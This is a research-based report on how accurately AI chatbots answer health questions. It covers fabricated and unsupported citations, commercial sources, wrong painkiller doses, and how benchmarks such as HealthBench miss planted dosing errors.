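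Librarians in Massachusetts found a similar divide in older products (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*). They published their results in October 2026 but ran the tests in August and September 2024, so most of the figures are out of date. They asked six tools for articles on a method of patient education and on diets for people with weakened immunity. They found that 70% of ChatGPT's citations did not exist, compared with 3% for Perplexity, which is built around web search, and none for OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians. A simple PubMed search returned only real papers, as any database would.

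Their second request asked for "real" articles, and the fabrication rate was lower than for the first request with ChatGPT and Claude but higher with Copilot and Gemini. The subject also changed between requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "real". Seifi and Seyfi's instruction not to fabricate did not prevent fabrication either.

Search does not fully remove the problem. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, used the free versions of four chatbots in March 2026 without logging in. They asked, in Italian, for ten articles on each of three subjects and repeated each request three times. Perplexity returned 83 items, but most were videos, blogs and other material rather than journal articles. Of the 27 articles, eight (30%) did not exist. A request for ten articles may lead a model to invent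 some when its search finds too few, although the study did not test this.

In the first two runs on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), ChatGPT gave 12 references that were correct in every detail. In the third run, with the same prompt in a new browser session, it gave only one correct reference, and nearly all the others were fabricated. Most studies in this field test each question only once, so they could miss this variation. A patient could miss it too, by trying a chatbot once, finding that the references check out, and trusting it from then on.

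### Grok 4: half the references or none

Seifi and Seyfi found that half of Grok 4's references did not exist, while Sidhu and colleagues found no fakes among about 180. De Caro and colleagues tested the free version of Grok, which they identify as an older model, and their results help narrow down the reasons for this difference.

| | Seifi and Seyfi | Sidhu and colleagues | De Caro and colleagues |
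|---|---|---|---|
| Date of test | March 2026 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Search | Off | Probably on | Probably on |
| Subject | Intensive care of the brain | Common surgical conditions | A food toxin, hospital cleaning, HPV vaccination |
| Request | Exactly ten journal articles, 2020 or later | References of any kind, or no request | Ten articles |
| References checked | 100 | About 180 | 82 |
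| Did not exist | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Definitions can't explain the gap. Sidhu and colleagues also counted irrelevant sources as hallucinations, which should have raised their figure.

The prompt probably explains some of the difference. A model that must name exactly ten recent journal articles may invent some to reach ten, whereas Sidhu and colleagues let the chatbots cite any number of sources, including hospital and charity websites. But De Caro and colleagues also required ten articles, and every article Grok named was real, though 11 of its 82 references had minor errors.

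The rate of invented references also seems to depend on the topic, since it varied across topics in Seifi and Seyfi's results. However, Grok-4 invented references on nine of their ten topics, including 10% of its references on blood pressure, where evidence is plentiful. An easier topic might have lowered the rate considerably, but probably not to zero in 180 references.

That leaves search as the best explanation. In one of De Caro and colleagues' runs, in March 2026, Grok returned only articles published that year, which a model working from memory could hardly have done. Seifi and Seyfi also point to retrieval when they discuss an earlier study in which OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length, had no hallucinations. But none of the three studies settled the question by running Grok on the same questions with and without search. The products may also have changed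 between August and March.

### What the percentage counts

The main results of a widely reported audit in *BMJ Open* are easy to mistake for a fabrication rate. In February 2025, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards misinformation. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the researchers judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson who followed them without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm.

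The chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer than on the other three subjects. Highly problematic responses were more common for questions that invited a list of answers than for questions with a fixed answer. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Meta AI made both refusals, one to a question about anabolic steroids and one to a question about alternative cancer treatments.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers also asked for scientific references. The average completeness score was 40%, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. A real paper cited without its volume or page numbers also counts as incomplete, so the score does not mean that 60% of the references were fabricated, and it can't be compared with the fabrication rates above. The audit is still good evidence that chatbots in early 2025 cited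 badly and sometimes cited papers that did not exist. The 50% figure for problematic answers is also hard to generalise because the questions were leading, and Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

Repeated citations can change a rate dramatically. Ettien and colleagues calculated theirs twice, first counting every citation and then counting each distinct one once.

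| Tool (2024 versions) | Share that did not exist, all citations | Share that did not exist, repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini | 63% | 72% |
| Copilot | 42% | 73% |
| Claude | 27% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 3% | 6.5% |
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% |

Copilot's figure changed the most between the two columns because it kept citing the same real papers, while its fakes were usually different each time. Its 118 real citations referred to 27 papers, while its 84 fake ones referred to 72. The first column is closer to what one person sees in one answer, and the second is the better guide for someone compiling a reading list from many answers.

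Failing to find a reference doesn't prove that a chatbot invented it, either. In their orthodontics test, Allaf and Ozcan used a program to look up each citation in PubMed and in Crossref, a registry of DOIs. Some searches found nothing, and others failed because the request to the database didn't go through. When Allaf and Ozcan counted both against the models, 89.8% of 500 answers contained a hallucination of some type. When they counted only the completed searches that found nothing, the figure was 74.2%, so 78 answers had been counted only because of failed requests.

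Even a completed search can miss preprints, books, clinical guidelines and articles in journals that the databases don't cover. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex, a broader index, to find 548 real works outside the biomedical literature that a search of PubMed alone could have missed. These gaps matter especially for patients' questions, because good answers often cite guidelines and health service web pages.

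Allaf and Ozcan's percentages are also shares of answers, whereas most others in this section are shares of references. If 10% of references are fake and the fakes occur independently, an answer with ten references has a 65% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice fakes cluster, as they did when ChatGPT was asked about HPV vaccination, so fewer answers would contain any, but those answers would contain more of them. A news report could accurately give either percentage, but readers would get very different impressions.

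### What a patient can expect now

Someone who types a short health question into a chatbot with default settings may get no references. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) entered 11 common search phrases about a wrist injury, such as "tfcc surgery", into four free chatbots on 3 August 2026. They did not log in, and search was available by default in all four chatbots. Perplexity gave links in all 11 answers, Copilot in five, ChatGPT 5.5 in one and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The researchers did not check whether the linked pages existed.

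A chatbot with search evidently doesn't always use it, or show what it found. A patient who gets an answer without links and asks for its sources is in much the same position as the researchers in the rosacea and scabies studies. The chatbot may then run a search, and the references will probably be real. Or it may write a list from memory, leaving the patient no easy way to tell how many are fake.

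When chatbots searched for references, the share that did not exist was mostly between zero and 7% in the tests described here. The main exception was Perplexity, which gave eight fakes among 27 articles. From memory, the best recent models invent roughly one reference in eight to one in four when they agree to answer. The 2026 models averaged about one in three, and small models do much worse. Small models' higher rate may affect people who use free versions. The Gemini that Ying and colleagues reached without an account was a Flash model, and in Topaz and colleagues' test of the previous generation, Flash gave far fewer real papers than Pro.

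If a link opens the page or paper named in the answer, the reference exists, though it may still not support the claim. If there is no link, the patient should search for the exact title and not rely on the reference if nothing turns up. All these rates come from models released by May 2026. Later models may well invent fewer references, but patients can't assume so until someone measures their rates.

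## Do the real references support the answers?

*Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives two examples of GPT-4 citing sources that didn't support its answers. In a test in early 2024, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which treats cardiac arrest with a current running in one direction. The page it cited was real but mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which use a lower current that runs both ways. GPT-4 also stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a study that had concluded the opposite.

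Peng and Feng's three checks are existence, support and adequacy, and a working link settles only the first. Suppose a parent asks whether melatonin helps children sleep, and a chatbot says yes and links to a trial. The source exists if the link opens that trial. It supports the claim if children in the trial slept better on melatonin. It may still be inadequate if the trial lasted two weeks and the parent plans to give melatonin every night for a year.

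Readers need to know which source belongs to which statement before they can check whether the source supports it. To judge whether the source is adequate evidence, they also need to know the study's design, its date, the people it covered and the publisher's reputation.

### How SourceCheckup tests support

Researchers at Stanford built an automated pipeline, SourceCheckup, to check support on a large scale. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, the preprint that introduced it, describe four steps:

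1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question that the page can answer. The pages come from the Mayo Clinic, which writes for patients, from UpToDate, which writes for doctors, and from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions.
2. The model under test answers in two or three sentences and gives web addresses for its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate medical statements. For example, one sentence gave the share of people with a certain genetic variant who develop disease from iron overload, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women. GPT-4 turned it into two statements, one for each sex.
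4. The pipeline downloads the cited pages, and GPT-4 judges whether each page contains the information needed to support each statement.

The last step compares every statement with every page, because some chatbots put a link after each sentence and others list them all at the end. A statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it. This favors the chatbots, since a statement passes even if the link beside it leads to the wrong page, as long as another linked page supports it.

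To test how reliably GPT-4 judged whether sources supported statements, three doctors assessed 284 statement-source pairs themselves. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because the majority verdict of three doctors is more consistent than one doctor's judgment. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, so it was about as good as another doctor. In a separate check of 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, doctors agreed with GPT-4 on 105.

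*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, April 2025) evaluated seven models on 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that none of their sources supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

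### One answer, two rates

The two figures for GPT-4o differ because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. Suppose a patient asks what to expect after keyhole gallbladder surgery, and a chatbot replies with six statements and links to two pages. The verdicts in this table are invented for illustration.

| Statement | Hospital page backs it | Charity page backs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
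| Most people go home within a day | Yes | No | Supported |
| Shoulder pain is common at first | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Gas used in the operation causes that pain | No | Yes | Supported |
| Most people can soon eat normally | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| Desk work is usually possible within two weeks | Yes | No | Supported |
| One patient in ten has diarrhoea afterwards | No | No | Unsupported |

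SourceCheckup would make 12 comparisons here. Five of the six statements are supported (83%), but the answer as a whole is not. A hundred answers like this would score 83% per statement and 0% per answer. The unsupported figure for diarrhoea may still be right, because the method tests only whether the cited pages contain a claim, not whether it is true.

In the preprint, GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per answer, and 69% of them were supported. If unsupported statements were scattered at random, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported (0.69⁶). The actual share was 54%, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some answers.

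One reason is that GPT-4 gave no usable source in more than 20% of its answers, although it was prompted for sources, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If those answers were about as long as the rest, they account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points of unsupported statements, and only about one statement in eight was unsupported in the answers that had sources. This is a rough estimate for one old model, but the difference matters because patients can see when an answer has no links but not when a linked page lacks the claim.

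Of the working links from GPT-4 with search, 96% supported at least part of the answer. For the four models without search, the share was between 32% and 56%. A patient who opened one of GPT-4's links and found support for part of the answer might have trusted the rest.

Questions based on the Reddit forum gave much worse results than questions based on Mayo Clinic pages. GPT-4 with search fully supported about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions and close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that one page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need sources from several fields. Many patients' questions are probably more like the Reddit ones.

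### Fabricated references and unsupported claims, counted apart

SourceCheckup tested models that are now old. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of checking to GPT-5 and counted fabricated references separately from unsupported claims. Med-V1 is a small language model that reads a claim with the title and abstract of one article. It writes an explanation and gives a score from −2 (the article clearly contradicts the claim) to +2 (the article strongly supports it). A score of 0 means that the article is unrelated or doesn't contain enough information.

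To train it, the researchers sampled a million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims from each, one the article could support and one it could refute. A search program found the ten most similar articles for each claim, and up to three larger models scored how well each article supported the claim. The researchers kept a claim and article pair only if at least two models gave the same score and the third was no more than one point away. This left about 1.5 million examples.

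Med-V1's verdicts matched the labels in five existing test collections about 73% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5's. Two annotators reviewed 200 of the disagreements and found that in about 70%, either Med-V1's verdict was defensible or the claim was badly written.

Jin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Five named a standard reference style, one asked for only a PMID, and one asked for only a DOI. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if it matched no article in PubMed. For the rest, they used Med-V1 to check whether the article at least partly supported the claim.

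| Instruction | References that matched a PubMed article | GPT-4o: matched article did not support the claim | GPT-5: matched article did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference styles | 44.6–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
| PMID only | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DOI only | Fewer than half | Over 80% | 47.5% |

Every PMID led to an article, but hardly any of those articles supported the claim. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a made-up number of about the right size will usually belong to some paper. In one case, GPT-5 made a claim about moisturising creams and gave the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

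GPT-5's rate of unsupported claims was no better than GPT-4o's in the five reference styles, and GPT-5 made 18.6 to 36.3 cited claims per answer, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o and 10.3 for human experts. GPT-5 therefore gave readers more supported claims, but also many more unsupported ones.

Forty questions are a small sample, and the rates partly reflect the method. The researchers mention no search tool, so the models probably answered from memory. Med-V1 also misses evidence that appears only in an article's full text. When Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, it found at least partial support for only 54.2%. It found no support for the other 46% or so, which is close to the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5. Guideline statements and chatbot answers differ in many ways, but the result makes it unlikely that half of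 GPT-5's matched citations actually lacked support.

Med-V1 marked about 5% of the guideline citations as contradicting their source. Annotators reviewed 100 of the marked citations and confirmed 32 contradictions. One guideline cited a trial as evidence that exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial had found no lasting benefit.

### Support in newer systems

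In recent tests, citations more often support part of a claim than point to an unrelated source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, used two models to judge whether each real paper supported the claim it was cited for. One model classified 16% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and the other classified 11% that way. Of the 3,342 real citations from DeepSeek-V4, 41% fully supported the claim and 46% supported part of it.

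A chatbot could make checking easier by quoting the relevant passage. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They asked 222 questions and told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, and another model judged whether they supported the claims.

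| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation supports at least part of the claim | Quotation supports the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotations usually supported only part of the claim. When the researchers searched the guideline sections for better quotations, its share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that it mostly chose quotations that were too narrow rather than making claims the guidelines didn't support. A patient who read only the quotation couldn't tell whether the guidelines supported the rest of the claim.

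These models received the right guidelines in advance, whereas consumer products have to find their own sources. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews that appeared. They used an automated classifier to compare statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one overview, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

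Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) found better results in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, which tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with search switched on. In answers about 20 health claims, the cited sources supported between 77% (Qwen Chat) and 89% (Perplexity) of the statements. The claims came from fact-checkers' published work, so pages addressing them directly were already online. The researchers also compared any passage without its own citation with all the sources in the conversation, which made support easier to find. Neither study gives a rate for chatbots in general.

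Support was also a poor indicator of whether the advice was right. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against rubrics written by physicians, and found no correlation between those scores and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no sources scored about the same as those with sources. The study could not establish why. Google's model may write mainly from what it learned in training and find matching citations afterwards, or the web pages themselves may be out of date or depart from medical consensus.

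### Who publishes the source

A page can fully support a chatbot's answer and still be an advertisement. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes research that Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues published that November. They asked six chatbots about stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, including questions like "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?". Snyder says that much more research is needed to confirm any benefit for these conditions, but private clinics already sell the treatments.

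The researchers ran 540 queries about stem cells, set in five cities, and collected 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and only 3.7% to government and other public institutions. The share of links to for-profit providers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The low shares for some chatbots show that a chatbot can answer questions about stem cells without relying heavily on sellers.

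Some of the businesses did not offer stem cells. Clinics selling applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people, accounted for 17.3% of the for-profit links, although none of the questions mentioned the therapy. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. A chatbot that relies on search can pass such pages on to people who never saw the search results.

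An active industry sells unproven treatments in this area, so the share would probably be lower for most health questions. The study also counted links rather than recommendations, and a chatbot may link to a clinic while warning against it. The danger is greatest when a chatbot's statement is supported only by a clinic's claim that its treatment works, because the statement would pass both the existence check and the support check.

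Measures of source credibility can miss this problem. Vykopal and colleagues rated between 77% and 92% of the sources for health claims as credible and hardly any as unreliable. They relied mostly on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets and other publishers, and left out sites without a rating. A small private clinic's site would probably have no rating, so citing it would not count against the chatbot.

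Google's search summaries also lean towards commercial publishers. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. The overviews relied more on sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government health services and academic health systems. Their sources scored lower on four of six standard measures of credibility, such as whether a page discloses its funding and shows when it was updated. All the differences were small, and the credibility scores were only very weakly related to the accuracy of the overviews. Commercial health publishers are not necessarily wrong, and they have less reason to mislead than a clinic selling the treatment it describes.

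Chatbots also cite blogs and other informal sources, as Perplexity did in the Italian-language test of free chatbots. But in *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, both chatbots' sources were medically acceptable. ChatGPT-4.0 mostly cited medical institutions, national health organisations and pages written for patients, while DeepSeek-V3 more often cited recent cancer research. The patient pages are probably more useful for understanding a diagnosis, but the research may matter more to someone choosing between two drugs with their doctor, if the studies included patients like them.

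Peng and Feng warn that when someone checks a doubtful source by asking a second chatbot, the two chatbots may agree because they draw on the same pages. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with health questions. Peng and Feng recommend comparing sources that rest on different evidence, and caution that even two separate institutions may rely on the same study.

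## How often are doses and guidelines wrong or invented?

A patient who doubts a reference can search for its title, but a dose has no title and often no link. "Take two tablets every four hours" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and the patient can act on it within a minute. Thresholds carry the same risk because people use them to decide whether to act. Examples include the temperature at which to call a doctor and the normal range for a liver test. Google's search summaries have given wrong ranges for liver tests.

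Bad medical instructions can do great harm even when an answer cites no sources. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites research on people taking newer blood thinners. When patients interrupted treatment on their own initiative, clotting events rose from 1.0 to 21.6 per 100 patient-years.

A model may invent a wrong dose, take it from an outdated leaflet, or reach it by misapplying a correct limit. The answer rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers count the answers that conflict with an official reference, whatever the cause.

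In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) listed 13 kinds of error that earlier research had documented in models' medical answers, and revised the list with a panel of clinicians.

| Group | Error types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Dosage, threshold, treatment, evidence fabrication | Taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache |
| Contextual | Missed contraindication, wrong diagnosis, additional diagnosis | Taking the acne drug isotretinoin while pregnant |
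| Urgency | Under-triage, over-triage | Waiting a few hours to see whether chest pain goes away |
| Omission | Omission, failure to seek information | Deciding without asking for details that matter |
| Calibration | Overconfidence, overgeneralisation | Calling a condition "definitely cancer" without good grounds |

An invented guideline recommendation can fall under two of these types. If a chatbot cites a guideline that does not exist, Farrow and colleagues call it evidence fabrication, and a search for the guideline's name will expose it. If the chatbot says guidelines recommend a treatment that contradicts the evidence, they call it a treatment error, and only someone who knows the real guidelines or looks them up will notice.

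### Painkiller questions checked against the label

In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) used the US drug label as the official reference. They collected 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, including 145 from Reddit and 77 adapted from existing collections of medical questions. Two people labelled every question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", and agreed on 222. "Ambiguous" meant that the question left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose, or needed a clinician's judgment.

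Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers took the most common answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
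| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |

A program that always answered "no" would get 49.6% right and never approve a prohibited dose. Accuracy is also a poor measure of danger. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra erred towards caution, approving only about half of the doses that the label permits.

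One Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the total came to 4,000 mg, the general daily maximum. It overlooked the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

That mistake was not an invention, and the rest of the experiment suggests that many of the other mistakes weren't either. When Kousar and colleagues put the label's dosing rules into the prompt, all eight models became more accurate, by a median of 3.7 percentage points, but the median change in the share of prohibited doses they approved was zero. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of prohibited doses. Six of the eight also became worse at noticing missing information. A chatbot that looks up the right label may still give the wrong answer.

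All eight models approved fewer prohibited doses when given a checklist reminding them to consider the drug's strength, earlier doses, elapsed time and missing details. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but its accuracy fell to 30.9% because it answered "ambiguous" far too often.

Asking the same question again would seldom reveal an error. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of questions. The models' stated confidence was also little help in spotting errors, since it was only slightly lower for wrong answers.

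These rates apply to adults, two drugs and US labels. Some "prohibited" doses are below the general maximum of 4,000 mg a day, because the label for Extra Strength Tylenol sets a limit of 3,000 mg. The models had to choose one of three verdicts, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use could ask when the patient took the last tablet. Most of the models are small or old. The two most recent, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, are the best guide to current products, and they approved between about one in seven and one in four prohibited doses.

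### Interactions, guidelines and custom chatbots

Kousar and colleagues left out children's doses and interactions between prescription drugs. Some medication studies test models on clinicians' tasks rather than patients' questions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) covers medication reviews in the UK health service, and *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) compares models with pharmacists at checking prescriptions. Results from these tasks don't carry over directly to patients' questions, because a prescription states the drug and its strength, which a patient may not know.

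The evidence on guidelines is also hard to apply to patients. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nwachukwu and colleagues, which found that models' treatment recommendations for muscle, bone and joint conditions did not agree with clinical guidelines. The study gives no rate for invented guideline recommendations, because a recommendation can disagree with a real guideline without citing an invented one.

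General measures of accuracy can't replace a count of wrong doses. Doshi put 200 real patient questions to six small models, and three other models rated the answers for six kinds of risky language, including dose instructions and orders to start or stop a treatment. For 50 of the questions, physicians had listed the points a good answer must contain. Doshi used these lists to calculate a hallucination rate, defined as the share of essential points that an answer didn't support, so leaving a fact out counted as much as contradicting it. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that a more complete answer is not necessarily more cautious about doses, but it doesn't show how often the doses were wrong.

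Patients can also choose chatbots that present themselves as medical. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT and publish them in its GPT Store. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 medical ones there in January 2026. They tested 1,500 of these, including the 1,000 most used, by giving each an exam-style case five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1 for factual accuracy, completeness, citations, reasoning and consistency with the case.

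The chatbots' average score was 0.92, but 25.13% scored 0.8 or lower. Incomplete answers also lost points, and five chatbots scored zero for declining to give medical advice, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot gave false medical information. The study didn't score doses separately. Its clearest finding for patients is that popularity was no guide to quality. A quarter of the 1,000 most used chatbots scored below 0.8, and neither the number of conversations nor the reviews rose or fell with the scores.

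### How HealthBench scores an answer

Developers often support claims about their models' medical reliability with a benchmark score. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them between a patient and a chatbot. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create them. Each conversation has its own rubric, made up of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. A grader model checks the criteria one at a time, and the score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points.

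Farrow and colleagues open with an example of two answers that differ only in their dosing instructions. One is safe, and the other gives a dose a hundred times too high, yet the same grader using the same rubric gives them indistinguishable scores. The criteria and points below are invented to show how this can happen.

| Criterion | Safe answer | Answer with the hundredfold dose |
|---|---|---|
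| Recommends the right drug (+7) | 7 | 7 |
| Says when to seek urgent care (+5) | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about other medicines (+4) | 0 | 0 |
| Promises a cure (−6) | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 12/16 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% |

Both answers recommend the right drug, and no criterion covers the dose. If the physician had added a −10-point criterion for "gives a dose above the safe maximum", the dangerous answer would have scored 2/16, or 12.5%.

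### One planted error at a time

To find out how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in answers to 500 HealthBench conversations and to questions from two other benchmarks. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks that physicians wrote about their own work, such as choosing a treatment or drafting notes. LiveMedBench draws on real cases from online medical sites and adds new ones regularly, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The procedure had five steps:

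1. OpenAI's o3 answered the question.
2. Two other models decided independently which of the 13 error types the answer could carry. Both had to agree. An answer that mentions no medicine, for instance, can't carry a dosage error.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added one error and left everything else alone. One example in its instructions cuts a course of steroid tablets for an asthma flare from 40 mg a day to 5 mg, too little to treat it.
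4. A program checked that the edit was small. Another model checked that the error was present, read naturally and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. A failed edit got one more attempt.
5. The benchmark's usual grader scored the original and the altered answer separately.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged whether the errors mattered. They assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair and the altered words highlighted. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one answer about a child's ear infection, aspirin had replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen as the suggested painkiller. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness.

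They were less sure about invented evidence. One altered answer supported a correct figure on hair transplants with a made-up analysis of more than 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought the invented analysis would not change the patient's treatment, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to agree to surgery.

The table gives the results for five of the error types and for all 13 together. The last column shows how often the HealthBench rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

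| Error type | Reviews saying it could change care | Score unchanged: HealthBench | Score unchanged: LiveMedBench | Score unchanged: HealthBench Professional | No relevant criterion (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage | 100% | 68.5% | 84.6% | 92.7% | 72% |
| Threshold | 100% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 90.9% | 88% |
| Treatment | 94.4% | 34.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45% |
| Under-triage | 100% | 23.6% | 64.1% | 85.8% | 24% |
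| Evidence fabrication | 50.0% | 65.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% | 95% |
| All 13 types | 80.3% | 57.7% | 76.6% | 89.2% | 66% |

Reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds mattered, though they saw only nine pairs of each type. Yet these errors were among the least likely to affect the score. A physician writing a rubric can hardly list every drug and number an answer might contain, though they can foresee that chest pain needs urgent care. HealthBench Professional probably did worst because it has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has 11.

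Planting an error in an answer sometimes raised its HealthBench score. A dosage error lowered the score in 19.9% of pairs and raised it in 11.6%. Fabricated evidence raised the score almost as often as it lowered it (15.6% of pairs versus 18.8%).

The results varied somewhat by grader. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the score stayed the same in 59.9% of cases with GPT-4.1, 51.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.0% with GLM 5.2. None of the three scored the original higher in most pairs. *RubricRobustness*, a 2026 test that included a medical grading system, found that graders reliably caught answers whose statements had been reversed but often failed to penalise irrelevant filler. A reversed recommendation is more likely to break a grading criterion than a changed number is.

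Farrow and colleagues chose the errors in the experiment, so their percentages measure how often the scoring misses such an error when one is present, not how often chatbots make one. A high score could be accurate for a model that rarely gets doses wrong, but the score alone can't establish that it is.

### What a published health score covers

OpenAI published a chart of HealthBench error rates for GPT-5 and earlier models. These models are now old, but the chart shows how such figures can mislead. GPT-5-thinking had inaccuracies in 1.6% of difficult conversations, compared with 12.9% for o3 and 15.8% for GPT-4o. Its error rate in high-stakes situations was 0.4%.

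The high-stakes figure of 0.4% comes from Consensus, a part of HealthBench that uses 34 general criteria shared by many questions. In the planted-error experiment, these criteria detected under-triage better than chance, but not wrong doses. The 0.4% is therefore better evidence that the model sends people to urgent care when it should than that its doses are safe. The 1.6% comes from a separate hallucination measure, which Farrow and colleagues did not test.

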